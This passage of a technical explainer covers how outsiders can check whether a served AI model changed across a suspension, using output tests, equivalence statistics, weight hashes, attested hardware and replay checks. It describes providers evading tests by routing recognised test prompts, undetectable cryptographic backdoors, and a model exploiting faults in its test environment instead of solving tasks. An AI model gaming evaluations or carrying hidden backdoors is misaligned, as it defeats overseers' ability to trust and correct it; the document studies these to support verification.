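2. The tester picks the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to as near zero as possible. This absorbs most of the shift from honest settings.
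3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. The tester repeats the procedure on locally generated answers under each legitimate setting, finds the count that 95% of these honest batches stay within, and takes the largest such count as the threshold.

On 26 honest endpoints for two open models, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To measure how often the test detects substitution, the researchers mixed answers from other models into batches of 200. When 10% of the answers were substituted, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and set-up. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the claimed models, with providers' default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

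| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The predecessor is the most relevant substitute for a suspended model, because a lightly updated snapshot would presumably resemble the original at least as closely as the predecessor does. The test usually detected the predecessor at a 10% share through one host, but almost never through another.

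A batch of 200 is also too small to reliably detect a substitute that handles very few requests. In this set-up, the test raises an alarm only if at least six answers score above 3. If a substitute handled 1% of requests, and all of its answers but no honest ones scored above 3, the test would raise an alarm less than 2% of the time.

What a pass means depends on which settings the test treats as legitimate. Mei and colleagues include versions of the model with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, so a quantized model can pass. A pass is therefore evidence, at best, that the weights are the same apart from rounding, not that the served configuration is the same. A narrower range of settings would catch more changes but flag honest providers more often. The researchers also gave the rank-based and equality tests the same tolerance, and neither ever detected 10% substitution in the main comparison.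 Both tests were the researchers' own adaptations of rival methods, so the result deserves some caution.

API-TAIL and the rank-based test both score answers with the claimed model's own probabilities, so only someone with its weights can run them. Anthropic could run them on Fable 5, but everyone else would have to trust that Anthropic's reference copy was the snapshot from June. Miao and colleagues use fingerprints that don't require weights, and they can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. After a pause, though, their method works only with a fingerprint taken before the pause.

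### A provider that recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that the provider treats testers like other customers. Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that recognises likely test questions, sends them to the genuine model, and sends everything else to a cheaper one. The tester then sees only the genuine model's answers and learns nothing about what customers receive. Well-known benchmark questions and the repeated one-letter prompts of logprob tracking are both easy to recognise. The routing needs no new technology, since Fable 5's classifiers already send requests to different models by topic. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method is reliable against a determined provider.

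Keeping up such a deception is much harder than starting it. Testers can make their requests hard to recognise by sending ordinary questions and asking for one answer to each, as in the rank-based test, or by resending requests from their own products. If a provider recognises each test request with 99% probability, the chance that it catches all 250 in an audit is about 8%. One missed request is unlikely to expose the provider, but many testers sending different prompts over several months would give it many chances to miss more. The provider would also struggle to pass off better answers for testers than for customers as an accident, and the engineers who maintained the system would know about the deception.

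A provider caught cheating on an output test could lose a great deal of trust. Researchers objected strongly to Fable 5's hidden safeguard even though Anthropic had disclosed it itself. This risk makes cheating unattractive for a prominent company but doesn't rule it out. The paper on the rank-based test also doesn't evaluate it against a provider that knows how it works.

### Backdoors that no test can find

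Cryptography allows changes to a model that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering the application.

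The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. The check fails on practically every input, and the model answers as usual, but if the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output.

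Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure. Someone who can query both the original and the altered model but lacks the key cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If a random input had one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of carrying a valid signature, the 3/*n* rule would require about 10<sup>39</sup> clean outputs to bring the bound down to that rate.

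Inspecting the model might reveal this backdoor, since the construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. The researchers also prove that backdoors can stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data, but only in two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. That proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has proved the same result for large language models.

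These theorems concern classifiers, but a dishonest provider could presumably add a signature check to the software that serves a language model. The theorems show that such a change is possible but give no evidence that any provider has made one. Ordinary changes such as quantization or retraining behave differently because nobody has designed them to escape detection. However many matching outputs an honest provider produces, they can't prove to someone who suspects it of bad faith that the model is unchanged.

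A backdoor that is never triggered may make no practical difference to a developer, but a regulator could reasonably worry about who holds the key. Comparing the model before and after the pause would not help the regulator if the backdoor was there from the start, because the model would be unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A client could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly, including how it chose its random numbers, but this requires the company's cooperation. The client could also add random noise to each input, which works only if the client knows roughly how much the attacker can alter the input.

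### Asking the model

Some users ask a restored model whether it has changed. Its answer is not evidence either way, because a language model cannot inspect its weight files or the server's records. It produces the answer from its training and the text it is given, and the provider writes part of that text.

For example, the 24 July version of Claude Opus 5's system prompt, published in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes a notice with the dates of Fable 5's release, suspension and return. According to the notice, these events came after the model's training data ends, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The notice also includes an instruction to confirm the events if asked. Willison (2026) reads this as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls, which is a sensible aim. But a user who asks Opus 5 about the suspension mostly gets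 Anthropic's account, and the notice doesn't cover whether the weights stayed the same.

Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 itself, dated 9 June, has no such notice. It includes an instruction not to confirm or deny claims the model cannot check about events after January 2026. With that prompt and no web search, Fable 5 would have no information about its suspension.

Opus 5's prompt also contains a passage for users whose Fable 5 requests were redirected to Opus 5. The passage appears as a quotation from the launch announcement but names Opus 5 as the fallback model, although the fallback in June was Opus 4.8. It also repeats the launch figure of under 5% of sessions, even though Anthropic had introduced a classifier on 1 July that flagged more harmless requests. Someone who asks Opus 5 how the safeguards worked at launch could therefore get a wrong answer taken directly from the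 provider's text.

Asking open models about themselves is no more reliable. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the models could often name their family and developer, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A short system prompt could usually make them claim to be another company's model.

Models can sometimes report accurately on text they have received. Willison, for example, describes a conversation in which Claude told him about parts of its instructions that Anthropic had not published. This ability does not extend to their weights, and according to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 often notes that it cannot introspect reliably.

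Output tests remain better evidence, as long as testers describe the results correctly. A clear difference between comparable samples refutes the claim that the output distribution is unchanged. Without one, the tester can only put a limit on the size of any change. With 1,000 answers to a question from each side of the pause, that limit is about 6 percentage points for an option chosen half the time. Any answer absent from the new sample probably has a rate below about 0.3%. Both figures apply only to that question, at the times and through the accounts that the tester sampled.

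## Capability evaluations before and after a pause

Comparing outputs can show that an endpoint's answers have changed, but not whether they have become worse, which is what most customers want to know. To find that out, a tester runs the same scored tasks on the endpoint before and after the pause and compares the scores. This takes more data than people tend to expect, and a small difference in how the tester sets up the two runs can affect the scores more than anything the provider did to the model.

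### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tasks. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the revised version of the paper, accuracy on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June snapshot called almost every number composite. It also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

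The first version of the paper tested the models only on primes, so a model could get full marks by calling every number prime, or zero by calling every number composite, without checking any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noted this and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost a capability. They use "capability" for something the model can do with some suitable prompt, and "behaviour" for what it does with the prompt it gets. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can easily change a model's behaviour while leaving its capabilities intact.

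The 84% in the revised paper is well above the 50% that a model would get on a balanced set by always guessing "prime". The difference probably comes from the choice of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that notices small factors and otherwise says "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March snapshot therefore probably had this modest skill, which the June snapshot did not display with the same prompt. The revised scores don't show whether a different prompt would have brought it back.

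On the programming task, the share of GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June score rose to 70%, while the March score stayed at 52%. The same answers therefore show either a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18, depending on whether the extra text is removed. The rise could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference is about ±19 points with 50 problems, if the two runs are treated as independent.

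Formatting can also produce a false improvement. GPT-4's score inside a question-answering agent rose from 1.2% with the March snapshot to 37.8% with a later one. The agent's software could read replies only in a fixed format, and the March snapshot sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

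Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction between capability and behaviour matters little to a developer whose product stops working. To serve both developers and readers interested in capability, an evaluator can score each answer twice, once exactly as the product would receive it and once with the formatting removed.

### Keeping the conditions the same

The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, using two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each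 level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness. At high effort in both, the gap is 45 points.

Switching to the Provider Adapter during a pause would make an unchanged model look much better. Using it both before and after the pause could hide a large loss of ability, because its scores are so close to 100%. Cutting the effort from max to low lowers the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by less than one point in the Provider Adapter.

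People do mix up harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness.

The items, tools and token limits must also match. The tester should keep the items private, because an updated model could have trained on any that were published during the pause. The temperature should be the one customers use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured and can make scores vary more from question to question.

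The grader can change too, particularly if it is a language model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had Claude Sonnet 5 rate answers on a seven-point scale and treated differences of up to 0.3 points as negligible. When Claude Opus 5 graded a sample of the same answers, its ratings were 0.36 points lower on average. Switching graders during a pause could make an unchanged model seem to have declined by more than 0.3 points. The tester can avoid this by keeping the old answers and having one grader rate both old and new ones after the pause, in random order and without dates.

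Even with all this fixed, the endpoint may vary. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how often models gave safe answers to questions about matters such as their own interests and human oversight. One unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A tester who ran the evaluation once before a pause and once afterwards could easily mistake such a difference for an update. Kaplan therefore ran every model twice and compared the two runs, which he calls a null test. A tester can do the same before a possible pause by running the evaluation on different days, as with output samples.

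### Safeguards and fallbacks

A full comparison would run the tasks with the safety classifiers off, to test the weights, and with them on, to test the service. Usually only the provider, or an evaluator with special access, can do both. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026).

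With the classifiers on, the evaluator needs to report three figures:

- the score of the service over all items, whichever model answered;
- the share of items on which a classifier refused a request or sent it to a fallback model;
- the score on the items that the original model completed alone in both runs.

The last two are the ones BridgeMind needed for its rerun of Fable 5.

For the third figure, the evaluator has to drop a task from both runs if a classifier intervened in either. Otherwise the two averages cover different tasks. Suppose a model solves 90% of 50 easy tasks and 50% of 50 hard ones, for an average of 70%. In the second run, a new classifier intervenes on half the hard tasks. If the evaluator drops those tasks only from that run, the average rises to 77%, although the model hasn't improved.

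### Testing for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between two scores does not show that the model is the same, because the test may have had little power. Lakens (2017) warns against this inference, which is common among evaluators, in *Equivalence Tests*. An evaluator cannot show that the difference is exactly zero, however much data they collect, but they can show that it is smaller than some amount that matters.

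The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For a model, the steps are:

1. The evaluator fixes an equivalence margin Δ, say 2 points, before seeing the new scores.
2. One test takes as its starting hypothesis that the model is now worse by Δ or more.
3. The other test starts from the hypothesis that it is now better by Δ or more.
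4. If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the evaluator declares the scores equivalent.

Let *d* be the new score minus the old one, and SE its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in *d*. The two conditions are

$$\frac{d+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\ge 1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\le -1.645$$

Together, the two one-sided tests require the 90% confidence interval, *d* ± 1.645 SE, to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its side. The burden of proof is on showing equivalence, so a small, noisy sample makes the model less likely to pass, whereas in an ordinary significance test such a sample makes it easier to report no difference. If the true loss is at least Δ, the model passes at most 5% of the time.

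When the evaluator has a record of every item, only the items whose outcome changed affect the result. Let *b* be the number answered correctly only before the pause, *c* the number answered correctly only afterwards, and *n* the total. Then

$$d=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n}-d^2\right)}$$

Here are four possible results with a margin of 2 points:

| Items | Correct only before | Correct only after | Difference in points | 90% interval | Conclusion |
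|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,150 | 110 | 100 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | Equivalent |
| 2,150 | 116 | 94 | −1.0 | −2.1 to +0.1 | Undecided |
| 2,150 | 130 | 80 | −2.3 | −3.4 to −1.2 | Worse, and equivalence not shown |
| 20,000 | 1,100 | 900 | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Worse, but by less than the margin |

The second and fourth rows have the same difference. With 2,150 items, the evaluator can't rule out either no change or a loss of just over 2 points. With 20,000, the evaluator can conclude that the model almost certainly got slightly worse, but that the loss is within the agreed tolerance.

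The parties have to agree on the margin in advance, because otherwise someone can widen it until the result fits. In his study of optimizations, Kaplan fixed the margin before the run and wrote his predictions into the analysis script. In his study of safe answers, he used ±5 points as a reference and stated that he had not fixed it before the measurements. Lakens recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice or, if nobody can say what that is, the smallest one the available budget can test.

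### How many items it takes

Suppose that a model gets 80% of items right, the margin is 2 points, and the error rate is 5%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of passing a model that hasn't changed. If the two runs are independent, each needs

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.02^2}\approx 6{,}850\ \text{items}$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of wrongly failing an unchanged model, split equally between the two tests. An evaluator who has only the old total score, without the results for individual items, has to use this formula.

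With item-level results, the evaluator can compare each item with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The share of items whose outcome changes between runs then replaces the term 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 (0.32). If that share is 10%, about 2,150 items are enough.

The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the model and the tasks. In his study of optimizations, Kaplan ran an unmodified model with seven billion weights twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks, and the outcome changed on nine of them (22.5%). At that rate, the evaluation needs about 4,800 items. Chen and colleagues ran two versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on opinion questions at a low temperature, and only 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers changed. An evaluator can measure the figure for the model being tested by running the evaluation twice before the pause.

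A 500-item benchmark run once before the pause and once after is too small to show equivalence within 2 points. The 95% interval for the difference between two independent runs is about ±5 points, so a drop from 80% to 76% could be due to chance. If the runs are compared item by item and 10% of outcomes change, the 90% interval is about ±2.3 points, so it extends past 2 points even when the two scores are identical.

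Repeating the runs makes the comparison more precise, because averaging *K* answers to each question divides the random part of the variance by *K*, as Miller shows. In an unchanged model, all of the variation between runs is random, so asking 430 questions five times each before and after the pause is as precise as asking 2,150 questions once each time. But 430 questions cover less of a skill than 2,150 do. And if an update made the model better at some questions and worse at others, repeats can't reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on questions outside the set.

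Related questions have a similar effect, because an update that spoils one answer about a passage will probably spoil others about the same passage. One reading test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. When he allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score was about three times as large. An evaluator would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that.

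These sample sizes also assume that the true difference is exactly zero. With 2,150 items and 10% of outcomes changing, a model that has really lost one point, which is within the margin, passes only about 43% of the time. A provider that expects small differences, for example from new inference software, should plan for a larger test. If classifiers intervene on 30% of items, the evaluator also has to start with about 3,100 to have 2,150 left.

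A customer who would be happy with a better model needs only the test for a loss of capability, which takes about 1,550 items. A regulator worried about hacking would also want the test for a gain, since a model that has become better at hacking may be more dangerous.

These evaluations are inexpensive to run on questions with short answers. At $12 per million output tokens, 2,150 answers of 5,000 tokens each cost about $130. Most of the difficulty is in finding enough good questions that a machine can mark reliably.

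### Long tasks and few attempts

The tasks that matter most for security take a model hours and are far more expensive to repeat. UK AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also given that checkpoint to its partners.

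Chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. AISI knew that the checkpoints were different, but an evaluator who didn't know, and who took "no significant difference" to mean "no change", would have reached the wrong conclusion.

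Other evidence does suggest the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier one had never completed it. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt, and the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps. Comparing step counts uses much more of the information in ten attempts than comparing successes and failures.

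An evaluator would need about 40 attempts before the pause and 40 after it to detect a rise in success rate from 30% to 60% with 80% power. Showing that two success rates near 50% match within 10 points would take about 430 attempts on each side of the pause. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the second comparison could use more than 40 billion tokens on each side.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a capability estimate can be very uncertain even when it is based on a suite of long tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, an eightfold range. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons at 80% reliability have been doubling about every 4.2 months, and at that rate an eightfold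 increase takes about a year. A provider comparing two headline figures this uncertain, one from before a pause and one from after, could not rule out a substantial decline.

A comparison on the same tasks would probably be more precise than the interval suggests, because some of the uncertainty presumably comes from the choice of tasks, and that part cancels when the evaluator compares results task by task. But the evaluator would have to treat cheating the same way in both runs. Sol often exploited faults in the test environment instead of solving the task. METR got 11.3 hours by counting these attempts as failures. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

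### What a passed evaluation leaves open

A model that passes a well-designed equivalence test very probably hasn't become much worse at the tested skills under the tested settings, but its weights may still have changed. In Kaplan's study of optimizations, rounding an open model's weights to 4 bits left its ratings equivalent to the original's within 0.3 points.

What an evaluation detects depends heavily on which skills it tests. When Kaplan went down to 3 bits, the ratings fell by only 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but by 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. An evaluator who tested only the word problems would have missed most of the damage. Even on a tested skill, a steady total can hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A clinic that relied on it for particular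 questions might have noticed more change than the totals suggest.

A capability score is also weak evidence about refusals. Kaplan's study of safe answers included 35 harmful requests, too few to reliably detect shifts in the refusal rate smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. A pass is even weaker evidence about rare failures. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that gives 2,150 clean answers could still fail about 0.14% of the time.

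The same study gives an example of a change that one setting hides. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions, three-quarters of them with subtly harmful answers, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct answers. With reasoning on, he found no detectable difference in how often the two declined to seek unneeded power or resources. With reasoning off, the first model declined 30 percentage points less often than the copy, and its share of harmful medical answers rose from 2% to 42%. These results measure conduct, and capability tests might show a different pattern. Still, an evaluator who tests a restored model only at its default reasoning budget can't assume that the result holds at other budgets.

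Kaplan also describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name, which OpenAI could point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. Kaplan notes that the researchers did not state how small a change their measurements could detect.

Providers can run much better comparisons than outsiders, and they already publish similar experiments when it suits them, as in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). To support a continuity claim, a provider could run the same kind of experiment with an old snapshot and a restored one.

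Even without planning ahead, a provider that had kept the old weight files could load both snapshots after the pause and run them side by side on the same machines, with the same grader, as many times as it liked. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels on both sets of files.

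## Hashes, attested hardware and proofs of computation

A provider that prepares before the pause can reduce the need to trust its labels. The quickest preparation takes minutes. The strongest evidence, a mathematical proof for each answer, still takes tens of times as much computation as generating the answer.

### Publishing a hash of the weights

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same one. To commit to its weights, the provider picks a random number called a salt, joins it to the weight file, and publishes

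$$C = H(\text{salt}\,\|\,\text{weights})$$

in a place that fixes the date, such as a public log that other people copy. The salt prevents someone with a stolen file from hashing it to confirm that it is genuine. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes.

Showing *C* again after the pause proves nothing by itself, because anyone can copy a string. Someone outside the company, such as an inspector, can use the commitment to check the provider's current file by hashing it with the salt. If the result is *C*, the file is the one from before the pause. The inspector still doesn't know which file the servers use to answer customers' requests.

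The commitment has to predate the pause. A hash of Fable 5's weights first published on 1 July would identify the restored model but would not show whether it matches the one used in June. Anthropic does not appear to have published a hash at launch. It may well have dated backups or storage logs, but outsiders would have to trust those.

A hash also changes when the same weights are saved in another format or split among a different number of machines. Anthropic serves its models on chips from three makers, and each may need the file arranged differently. A provider can avoid false alarms by hashing the weights in one fixed order and format and keeping the program that converts them for each chip, so that an inspector can rerun the conversion.

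Publishers of open models can already do something similar. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) explores how they could sign their files with Sigstore, a system built for open-source software, so that anyone who downloads a model can check where it came from. For closed models, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches a rule for an international agreement under which developers would give at least one independent body a commitment to every checkpoint, and to the scaffolding and everything else they use at inference, without revealing any of it.

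### Attested hardware

Attestation connects a measurement to a machine that is actually running. It works roughly as follows:

1. When a server starts, a protected part of the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs and records the result.
2. If the operator has set it up that way, the record also includes a hash of the weights.
3. The chip signs the record with a key that its manufacturer has certified. It includes a fresh random number from the user, so the operator cannot replay an old signature.
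4. The user's software checks the signature and compares the record with a public list of releases.
5. The user's software encrypts the request so that only the measured machine can read it.

Without the last step, an operator could show an attestation from one machine and send the request to another.

Apple uses this design in *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too complex for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's description, which a user reposted on ComputerBase, a device gives its request key only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Outsiders can inspect those releases, check the log's consistency and boot a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports. Apple has also released the source code that builds and validates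 the attestations, according to AppleInsider.

Apple designed this system for privacy, and it is less clear how much it would show about a model's continuity. Apple promises that the attestation includes "all code" on the server, but weights are data, so swapping the model might not change the measurement. The contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas captured, also mentions configuration that can change while the server runs. And a device accepts any release in the log, including one added yesterday. The log gives outsiders a public history of changes, which is much more than Fable 5's customers had, but it doesn't prevent Apple from making them.

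Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Someone who suspects Apple of cheating gains little from a signature that Apple controls. Attestation is stronger evidence when one company makes the chip and another runs the service, because a false attestation would normally require both to cooperate. The list of expected measurements also has to be public. Google's Private AI Compute checks attestations against reference values that Google keeps internally, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, so users cannot make the comparison themselves.

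Some companies now sell attested access to large open models. Tinfoil (2026) offers a service that ties each request to specific model weights. One way to do this is to build a tree of hashes over the disk that holds the weights and put the top hash in the measured configuration. The machine then checks each block of the disk against the tree when it reads that block. If the model is open, the customer can calculate the expected top hash from the published files. A customer of a closed model can't do that, but could still check that the top hash was the same before and after a pause, which is enough to support a claim that the weights are identical.

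The signature requires very little computation, because the machine measures its software once, when it starts. The main burdens on the provider are engineering work and a restricted choice of chips. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on particular confidential-computing GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. If that is right, Anthropic could attest only some of the machines that serve its models.

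The bigger difficulty is physical access. In 2025, several research teams showed that a person who can open a server can tap the connection between its processor and memory and recover secrets the hardware is supposed to protect, in some cases including attestation keys. With a stolen key, an operator could sign any measurement for any machine. Nvidia treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Attestation is therefore still good evidence that remote attackers, careless engineers and dishonest staff without access to the machines have not changed the model. It is weaker evidence that a provider that owns the building has not changed it, unless someone else guards the servers.

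### Rerunning a sample of requests

If the provider gives a trusted party the weights, the settings and a sample of real requests with their answers, the trusted party can rerun the requests on its own machines. Comparing the text directly would produce false alarms, because rounding sometimes changes a token and everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Token-DiFR that accounts for these rounding differences.

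The method relies on how most serving software draws a random token. The software generates a random number *g<sub>i</sub>* for every candidate token *i*, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, adds it to the token's logit *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, and picks the token with the highest total. If the *g<sub>i</sub>* follow a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it at that temperature. The random numbers come from a seed, so someone who knows the seed can generate them again, and then only rounding differences remain unpredictable.

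The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass. At each position, let *t*\* be the provider's token and *t̂* the token that the checker would have picked. The score is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the tokens match, δ is zero. Suppose that two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the temperature is 1, and the seed adds 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the checker picks the first token. If rounding on the provider's machine moved the logits to 1.94 and 1.06, the provider would get 2.14 and 2.16 and pick the second. δ would be only 0.1, the sort of gap that rounding produces. A different model would more often pick tokens whose totals are far below the checker's highest. The checker caps very large values of δ, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

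Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Token-DiFR distinguished weights rounded to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more text to detect. When the software stored its intermediate results for earlier text in 8 bits, the checker typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, which is still only a few long answers. The provider does no extra computation, and the checker's single pass often processes tokens three to five times as fast as the model generates them.

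The method was less reliable when the checker had to tolerate different hardware. With honest runs from two types of GPU pooled together, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Matching the provider's hardware fixed this. Honest runs on one software package differed about as much as the 8-bit change did, so the researchers left that package out of their main baseline. They also didn't test a lightly retrained snapshot, which might be a customer's main worry after a pause. Retraining should produce larger scores than rounding does, but the number of tokens needed to detect it is unknown.

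Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. The researchers simulated a provider that served a quantized model and adjusted its temperature so that its answers looked as probable as the original's. A check on average probabilities then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the switch. The provider must not be able to choose the seed afterwards, because it could then search for one that makes the wrong model's answer look right.

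TOPLOC, an earlier method, uses the model's internal calculations instead. As the provider generates an answer, its software records the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial. Such fingerprints usually take 5 to 20 bytes per token. The checker recomputes the values and compares them with the record. TOPLOC's developers reported no false positives or false negatives in their own tests. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a training run spread over computers that the organisers did not trust. The validators could check work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it. They could also check just a random sample, since no participant knew which answers the validators would pick.

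Karvonen and colleagues are less positive about TOPLOC, although they are comparing it with their own methods. They found that its single threshold missed small changes such as quantization. More fundamentally, TOPLOC shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could produce the text another way, run the genuine model over it, and send valid fingerprints. This would save little computation, but it would let the provider tamper with answers. The researchers' own version of this approach, Activation-DiFR, has the same gap, but it detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

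Exact replay would make all these statistics unnecessary. With batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is, the checker only has to see whether two results are identical. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two separate machines with H100 GPUs, in which every hash of the prompt, logits and tokens matched. Results from an A100 differed slightly from those of an H100, so the checker needs the same type of chip as the provider. Thinking Machines Lab's first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds on a workload that ordinary software finished in 26, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Thinking Machines Lab has since used such software in production training runs, with an overhead it estimates at about 5%. The overhead may be higher when serving many customers at once.

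Whichever method the checker uses, it should choose the requests from users' own copies, because a provider that supplies the sample can leave out requests it handled differently. The checker also needs the weights, the hidden system prompt, the seeds and people's private conversations. Ordinary customers of a closed model will never have these, as Song points out, so they have to trust the checker instead of the provider.

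### Zero-knowledge proofs

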